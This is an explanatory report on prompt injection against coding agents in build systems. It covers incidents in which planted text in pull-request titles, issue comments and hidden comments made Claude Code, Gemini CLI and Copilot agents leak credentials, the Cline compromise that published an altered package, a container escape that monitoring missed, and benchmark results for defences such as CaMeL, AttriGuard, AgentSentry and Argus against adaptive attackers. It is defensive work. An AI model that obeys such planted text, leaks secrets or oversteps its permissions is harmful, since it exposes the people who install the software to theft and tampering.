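### Review agents that revealed secrets

Many projects run coding agents inside automated build systems, which test and publish software. On GitHub, each job runs on a machine called a runner. According to Microsoft, a runner may hold cloud credentials and the tokens a project uses to publish packages. An agent that reviews pull requests or sorts issues there can start as soon as a stranger submits one, with no user watching.

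In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack that made three companies' agents reveal such secrets. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the details.

| Agent | Where the planted text was | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Paid $100 and blocked one tool |
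| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of the design |

Only the attack on Anthropic's agent used a pull request. The attack on Copilot needed a person to assign the issue to the agent, while the other two started automatically.

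The agents leaked the secrets through GitHub. Anthropic's agent, for example, could publish them in its review, where the attacker could read them. Blocking access to other websites wouldn't prevent this, because a review agent needs access to GitHub to post its review.

None of these responses removed the capabilities that made the attack possible. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle with different text, and that Google's agent had the same tools as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard identifier that security scanners use to find known flaws. Teams using older versions might therefore never learn of the risk.

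Researchers later attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were running on their own GitHub projects. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), a planted GitHub issue let them run commands through Claude Code and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches and this time assigned a CVE. Other organisations may have had the same weakness, because the companies shipped similar default settings to customers.

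An agent can leak an API key without using a shell. Microsoft found that Anthropic had isolated the shell in its GitHub agent but not the tool for reading files, which could open a file containing the agent's key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May. Microsoft had begun its research after seeing real injection attempts in public projects.

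*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports 496 confirmed exploitable flaws in a search of 13,392 agent workflows, the files that define such jobs. That is about one for every 27 workflows, and the search may have missed others. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven kinds of attack on real workflows in temporary projects, and two of them also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

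### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding tool whose makers have reported 5 million installs. In December 2025 they added a Claude agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub. The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could give it text to read by opening an issue.

According to Khan (2026) in *Clinejection*, the only secret directly exposed to the agent was the key that paid for its use of Claude. But the agent's job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files and wait for the publishing job to load them. That job held the publishing keys, which also worked for Cline's normal releases.

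Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no response to several follow-ups, and made it public on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the team removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But the team deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Khan then forwarded an anonymous claim that stolen keys still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

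Prompt injection was probably the first step, but the primary sources don't prove it. Cline confirms that the agent was vulnerable and that the intruder used the exposed token, but doesn't establish how the intruder got it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the agent the "most obvious path". *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) identifies an issue on Cline's project whose title contained a planted instruction, apparently copied from Khan's public test. Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project, according to a clarification in the AI Incident Database (2026), so someone else presumably opened that issue.

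The injection is not established, although the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) presents it as fact. The number of machines is also uncertain because it comes from about 4,000 downloads, which can include repeat downloads by one machine and downloads by automated systems.

The harm was small. Cline found no malicious code or stolen user data. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. But the intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

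Cline reduced what an attacker could do by removing the agent, no longer using the cache in publishing jobs, and deciding that any future automation of this kind would be read-only with no shell. In its post-mortem, Cline described the original setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### The same agent in three places

The same agent, following the same planted instruction, can do very different amounts of damage depending on where it runs.

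| Where the agent runs | What it can reach | Who it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own machine | Everything the developer's account can, including saved keys and other projects | The developer and their employer |
| Isolated container | The project's files, plus any keys and connections that the developer adds | Mainly people involved in that project |
| Build system with publishing keys | The project's code, its secrets and possibly its releases | Anyone who installs the software |

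A container is a partly closed-off environment on a computer, with its own files. It protects the rest of the machine only if it is set up well. Eykholt and colleagues got out of the bug-fixing assistant's container onto the open internet, and found that it could also read copies of other projects connected to the assistant. The existing monitoring didn't flag this because the activity came from a trusted internal service. NVIDIA recommends a separate virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer, and considers a container less effective. The AI Now Institute also warns that an attacker may be able to break out of a sandbox, citing two flaws reported this year in Claude Code's sandbox.

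Even a perfect container doesn't make the agent's code safe. If a hijacked agent adds a harmful line and the developer accepts it, that line will later run outside the container.

A shared cache undid the apparent isolation of Cline's issue-sorting agent, which ran in a temporary environment and couldn't change the project's code. Developers therefore have to consider everything a job shares with other jobs, as well as its own permissions.

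A compromised build system can harm people who have never used the agent, because they trust the publisher. Their computers may install a new release automatically, and a release published with a stolen key can look like any other. One agent that follows injected instructions in a build system can be enough to compromise thousands of machines, whereas an agent on a developer's own machine compromises only that one. This greatly increases D, the average loss from each completed action in the formula for expected loss. A cap like the one on a payment agent wouldn't help much, since the attacker only has to publish once.

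Microsoft observed a related attempt that didn't need a shell or a publishing key. Someone used a fake feature request to get an agent to add harmful code to a project's documentation and propose the change. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have stolen login tokens from visitors to the documentation site. The project was a copy of a larger one, and Microsoft thinks the attacker used the copy to test which instructions worked.

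### What can't be undone

A bank or card company can sometimes refund a payment, and most of the cryptocurrency taken from Grok's wallet was returned after negotiation. Deleted files can be recovered only if a copy exists somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Shared code usually survives because other developers have copies, but a local database or unsaved work may not. An agent with access to the backups can delete those too. One of the instructions Sewani found on live websites targeted what looked like a backup directory.

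The owner of a leaked key can revoke it, but can't take back anything that someone has already copied with it. Revoking a key can also go wrong. The npm page that Cline checked showed no active tokens, yet the exposed one still worked eight days later. Cline then had to check nearly two months of releases for tampering. Withdrawing the altered version couldn't remove OpenClaw from machines that already had it, so users had to do that themselves.

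Discovering the attack afterwards therefore helps less than it does with a card payment, because a company that finds a leaked key in its logs can only limit further damage. Unit 42's severity scale likewise ranks attempts to destroy or leak data above attempts to take money.

How much an organisation can recover depends largely on what it did before the attack. If the agent deletes a folder but can't write to the backups, the organisation may lose only an afternoon's work. Cline has stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so an intruder can no longer steal one and use it a week later.

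## Defences: filtering the text or limiting the action

Backups and short-lived keys reduce the damage after an agent has obeyed a planted instruction. Other defences act earlier. Some make the model less likely to follow the instruction, which lowers p in the formula for expected loss. Others limit what the resulting action can do if the model still follows the instruction, which lowers q or D.

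### Making the model less likely to obey

The easiest defence to add is to mark outside text. In spotlighting, the agent's software puts delimiters around each tool result or encodes it, and the developer adds a rule that nothing inside counts as an instruction. Another version repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the model reads it last. In AgentDojo tests by He and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 16.9% of the time with no defence, 18.3% with spotlighting and 15.2% with the repeated request. Repeating the request cut the rate on Llama 3.3 70B from 15.5% to 7.5%. Kashyap and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 failed to resist 97.3% of their attacks with or without delimiters.

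Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, the user's request second and tool results last. OpenAI researchers described this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The model still has to recognise the source of each passage, and Ye and colleagues found that it relies largely on how the passage sounds.

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks, often with another model, and train the agent's model to ignore them. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. In tests by He and colleagues, it followed the two strongest attacks 0.8% of the time, compared with 22.1% and 18.8% for the ordinary version. But training may not cover unfamiliar attacks. With no defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed a well-known type of override 1.5% of the time and a message posing as the user 33.0% of the time. The researchers suspect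 that the well-known type had appeared in its training data.

A detector reads each tool result before the agent does, and flags or removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. Small classifiers often block harmless text too. With one classifier, PIGuard, Gemini completed only 34.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.6%. An ordinary language model asked to find and delete instructions did much better, with 54.3% of tasks completed and 0.5% of attacks successful. Detectors can also miss text that the agent's model can still interpret. Kashyap and colleagues cite research in which a simple respelling got past commercial filters up to 100% of the time, and the target model still followed the instructions.

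### Attackers who adapt

These results come from fixed attacks. He and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the user's task and the defence, could see how the defence responded, and had 200 tries at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. A language model rewrote the planted text between tries. They adapted the method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
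|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (PIGuard) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| Language model that deletes instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
| Comparison with a second run that hides the user's request (MELON) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
| Training (Meta SecAlign) | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 24.6% |

He and colleagues consider such a well-informed attacker unlikely in practice, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But they show why none of these defences gives a guarantee. Each relies on a model to judge text, and a persistent attacker can try endless wordings of the same request in search of one that the model misjudges.

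Some attacks contain no instruction to detect. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which someone with a legitimate part in a task supplies false information about something they have no right to decide. In one, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to rely on the shop's record. That record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false claim that the authorised amount is $1,074.99.

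Across five models, a detector that removed suspicious text cut the success rate of direct instructions from 15.0% to 2.4%. For false claims about the current situation, the rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%. Such claims look like ordinary evidence, so a detector would have to check who is entitled to set a refund, for example, as well as recognise what an attack looks like.

### Limiting the agent's powers

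Least privilege works better when the agent's powers change with the task. A tool filter, for example, chooses the tools a request needs before the agent reads any outside text, and withholds the rest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one in *AgentSentry*. On GPT-4o, it cut attack success from 26.2% to 5.6% and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 78.4% to 72.2%. On Qwen3-Max, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks, down from 85.6%, probably because the filter had withheld tools the agent needed partway through a task.

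Filters like this can't stop the false refund, because the agent needs the refund tool. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested Progent, which writes a policy for each task covering the permitted tools and their details. With Progent, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% without it, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

*Isolation* limits what an agent can reach, whatever tools it has. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, block most network connections, or let it browse without the user's logins. Isolation has the same weakness as a tool filter, because the agent must still reach whatever its task requires.

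A developer can also isolate the untrusted text from the part of the agent that chooses actions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that collects several such designs. They limit which tasks an agent can perform in order to improve security.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that has tools but never sees outside text and another that reads outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025) explains what CaMeL adds in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and gives a harmless example, in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in their latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

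1. The planning model reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The software checks that the answer has the form of an email address, and labels it as untrusted because it came from the email.
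4. Before sending anything, the software checks its policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is on the user's list of known contacts, the reminder goes out. If not, the software asks the user.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never receives that instruction, so the program has no step for forwarding. The second model may follow the instruction, but it has no tools. The most it can do is return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the software then needs the user's approval before sending the reminder there.

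Without the labels, the two-model design would have sent the reminder to the stranger. The labels record where each value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, add that outside data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. This limit holds however the attacker words the instruction, so it is a much stronger property than a low attack success rate.

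### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Other researchers have since tested CaMeL as a comparison for their own defences or attacks.

| Test | Model | Attack success without and with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 38.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 37.0% |
| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | Average of five models | 17.0% → 1.3% | 95.3% → 13.3% |
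| Kashyap and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 45.2% | 98.4% → 77.0% |

CaMeL makes agents less useful mainly because it has to plan before seeing any of the material it will work with. If an email contains an unexpected question, a person can change their plan, but CaMeL's planning model can't because it can't read the email. The loss of usefulness was greatest in Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' test, where many amounts and recipients had to come from material the agent found along the way. The low attack rate in that test is therefore less impressive, since an agent that rarely finishes a task gives an attacker few actions to corrupt. Better planning may help, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable.

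The high attack rate that Kashyap and colleagues report for CaMeL is harder to explain. In 15 of their 126 scenarios the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but those scenarios account for at most 12 percentage points of the rate. Their agent also does everything through shell commands, which may have weakened CaMeL's protection, because a policy for a tool that can run any command is much harder to write than one for a tool that only sends email.

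*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turned three existing collections of agent tasks into injection tests, covering personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. None of the defences it tested, including CaMeL and Meta SecAlign, was consistently strong on both security and usefulness.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL can record that a refund amount came from the buyer, but it can't check whether the amount is correct. A policy could reject every amount from a buyer, which works if the shop has its own record of the amount. But an agent that pays invoices normally has to take the amount from the company that sent the bill.

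Wang, Xiang and colleagues distinguish these cases by who has the authority to set a value. A supplier is allowed to change the amount on its own bill, so a false amount there is ordinary fraud, whereas an unrelated email that changes the amount is injection. A security policy can make the same distinction only if someone has specified who may set each value, and even then it wouldn't catch a supplier that puts a false amount on its own bill.

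Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, show how strict such a policy can be. Their system checks CaMeL's whole plan before any tool runs, using rules such as

AG(sends money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source. Under the rule, whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may be tainted. This would block the PayPal.me instruction, but also payment of a genuine invoice whose details the agent had read in an email. When a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model how it does so, so that the model can try another plan. Ordinary CaMeL might detect the same problem only at the last step, after the agent had done most of the work.

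CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent never treated it as a command, but included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the requests it receives as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

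The researchers fixed this by having agents send each other instructions and outside data separately. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The failure was therefore rare with these attacks, but an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could try to trigger it.

Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to do this and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

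### Testing why the agent wants to act

AttriGuard and AgentSentry, both from early 2026, let the agent read outside text and plan as it goes. They test whether the agent would still propose each action if the outside text had less influence.

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, checks a tool call by running the model a second time on a weakened copy of the outside text. To make the copy, another model turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into statements about what the text asks for. For example, "send the report" becomes "the text says someone should send the report". The copy keeps the facts but no longer addresses the agent. If the second run produces an equivalent tool call, the software carries out the original call. If not, it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

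None of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard. Agents completed 67.4% of ordinary tasks on Gemini and 54.3% on Llama with AttriGuard, which was more than without it on Gemini and slightly fewer on Llama. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, though with only 61 cases, the true rate for Gemini could be from about 2% to 16%. Every successful adaptive attack got the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task.

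AgentSentry, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, makes a similar comparison each time a tool returns a result. It looks for passages that seem to direct the agent, then checks whether the agent would still propose the same action without them. It also looks for a gradual shift in influence over three steps. When it detects a takeover, it removes the passages and lets the agent continue with the user's task. In one group of tests, agents under attack completed 92.3% of tasks when AgentSentry removed the passages and let them continue, compared with 55.4% when it stopped at the first alarm.

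With AgentSentry in place, no attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo cases on each of three models, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. In longer tasks, where planted text had to survive for up to 24 steps, pass through memory or combine with text from other sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also wrote attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own methods. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked against AgentSentry, both by presenting a false recipient as ordinary data.

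Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and found average attack success rates of 1.5% to 7.3%, whereas its creators had found 0%. AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks, compared with 2% to 5% for AgentSentry. But each team's defence did best in that team's own tests, so a comparison by a team without a defence of its own would be more convincing. Both defences rely on a model's behaviour to decide what to block, so neither can provide CaMeL's kind of guarantee.

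### Enforcement in the operating system

In November 2026, Kashyap and colleagues described Argus, which checks an agent's actions in the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the core program that other programs must go through to open a file, start a program or use the network. An attacker may find a new way to word an instruction or an unexpected tool to carry it out, but stealing a file still requires opening it and sending it somewhere.

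Argus works out from the user's request which files and sites the agent may use, and for what. It pauses risky operations, such as sending data or deleting files that existed before the task began. If the request or the developer's settings clearly allow an operation, Argus lets it continue. Otherwise a small language model checks whether the operation fits the task. Argus also tracks sensitive data, so a program that has read a password file can't send anything to a site the user didn't name unless the small model allows it. When Argus blocks an operation, it stops only the program responsible and lets the agent try another approach. After ten blocks, it ends the session.

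| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% |

Kashyap and colleagues ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if any run succeeded, so these rates are higher than the rates per attempt would be. They report that Argus defended against 74.1% of attacks on average, but this includes attacks that the models refused by themselves. The average reduction in attack success, 28.6 percentage points, is a better measure of what Argus added.

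The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Argus worked best against attempts to run the attacker's commands or steal credentials, and worst against attacks hidden in files, web pages and search results. Those attacks use the same file reads and web requests as legitimate tasks, so the decision is often left to the small language model. Argus cannot stop attacks that use only permitted operations, such as writing false information into a file that the user asked the agent to edit.

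### Why people approve too readily

A confirmation step can catch what software misses, because the user may know that a refund is wrong or an address is unfamiliar. But nearly every request is harmless, so users have little reason to keep reading them. Approving without looking saves time and rarely leads to a bad result that would teach them to be more careful.

False alarms make it harder for a user to spot a real attack. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, one of them under attack, and checks with the user whenever its defence raises an alarm. At the rates that Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured on GPT-4o, AttriGuard would interrupt about 257 harmless tasks and AgentSentry about 21. Even if AttriGuard caught the attack, the user would have to pick out the one bad request among about 258.

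There is little direct evidence of how quickly people stop reading approval requests. The CaMeL researchers treat user fatigue as a well-known problem. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that approvals which users "passively click through" may create an illusion of oversight. Neither gives a rate, and the Forum lists the effect of fatigue as a question for future research. Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack in March 2025 while jet-lagged. Hunt's tiredness didn't come from repeated approvals, but his case shows that even an expert's attention can lapse.

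Asking for confirmation less often should help. The Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions and suggests that routine steps could run without it. The Forum thinks checking every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. But deciding what counts as routine is difficult, because attackers can make a harmful action look ordinary.

### Delay and money

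Marking text, or spotlighting, adds little delay. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini, an average task under attack took 11.5 seconds with no defence, 12.6 with spotlighting, 32.4 with AttriGuard and 165.5 with CaMeL. Even when nobody was attacking, AgentSentry raised the average task time on Qwen3-Max from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to start, but its developers don't report how much its later checks slow the agent.

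CaMeL used about 127,000 input tokens and 23,000 output tokens per task on Gemini, compared with 12,000 and 800 for the undefended agent. AI companies usually charge by the token. If input cost $1 per million tokens and output cost $10, each task would cost about 36 cents with CaMeL and 2 cents without it.

Whether the extra 33 cents per task is worth paying depends on how much the agent can lose. CaMeL would pay for itself if it prevented a loss in at least one task in 15,000 for an agent that could lose $5,000, or one in 150 for an agent with a $50 limit. These figures leave out the tasks that CaMeL fails to complete, which may cost a business more than the tokens. Strict limits on planning therefore make the most sense for agents that do predictable work with a lot at stake.

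### What the Frontier Model Forum asks for

The Forum's brief divides responsibility between the companies that make the models, the organisations that offer agents to users, and the users themselves.

- **Developers** should anticipate how others will use their models, help those organisations add safeguards, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory.
- **Deployers** should run agents in sandboxes, apply least privilege, check inputs and outputs, monitor for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigating incidents.
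- **Users** should decide what an agent is for, understand the risks, and grant or revoke its permissions accordingly.

The brief advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits that can't be overridden by text in the agent's context. It also suggests that higher-risk agents shouldn't have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. But it sets no required level of protection and no deadline.

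It recommends combining detectors with firm limits, which should work well when different attacks get past each. If a detector misses one attack in ten and a limit fails to stop one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both if the failures are independent, but often they aren't. When Zhang, Bertran and colleagues added checks on the agent's actions to their detector, attack success was 7.0%, compared with 6.6% for the detector alone. A false refund amount, for example, can get past a detector because it resembles ordinary evidence, and then past a check on actions because the payment resembles an ordinary refund.

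The brief also advises granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, though it acknowledges that this works poorly for recurring jobs. For example, a user whose agent updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would have to grant access each time. Users can follow this advice only if the product lets them control permissions this way. Much of what the Forum asks of users therefore depends on choices that developers and deployers have already made.
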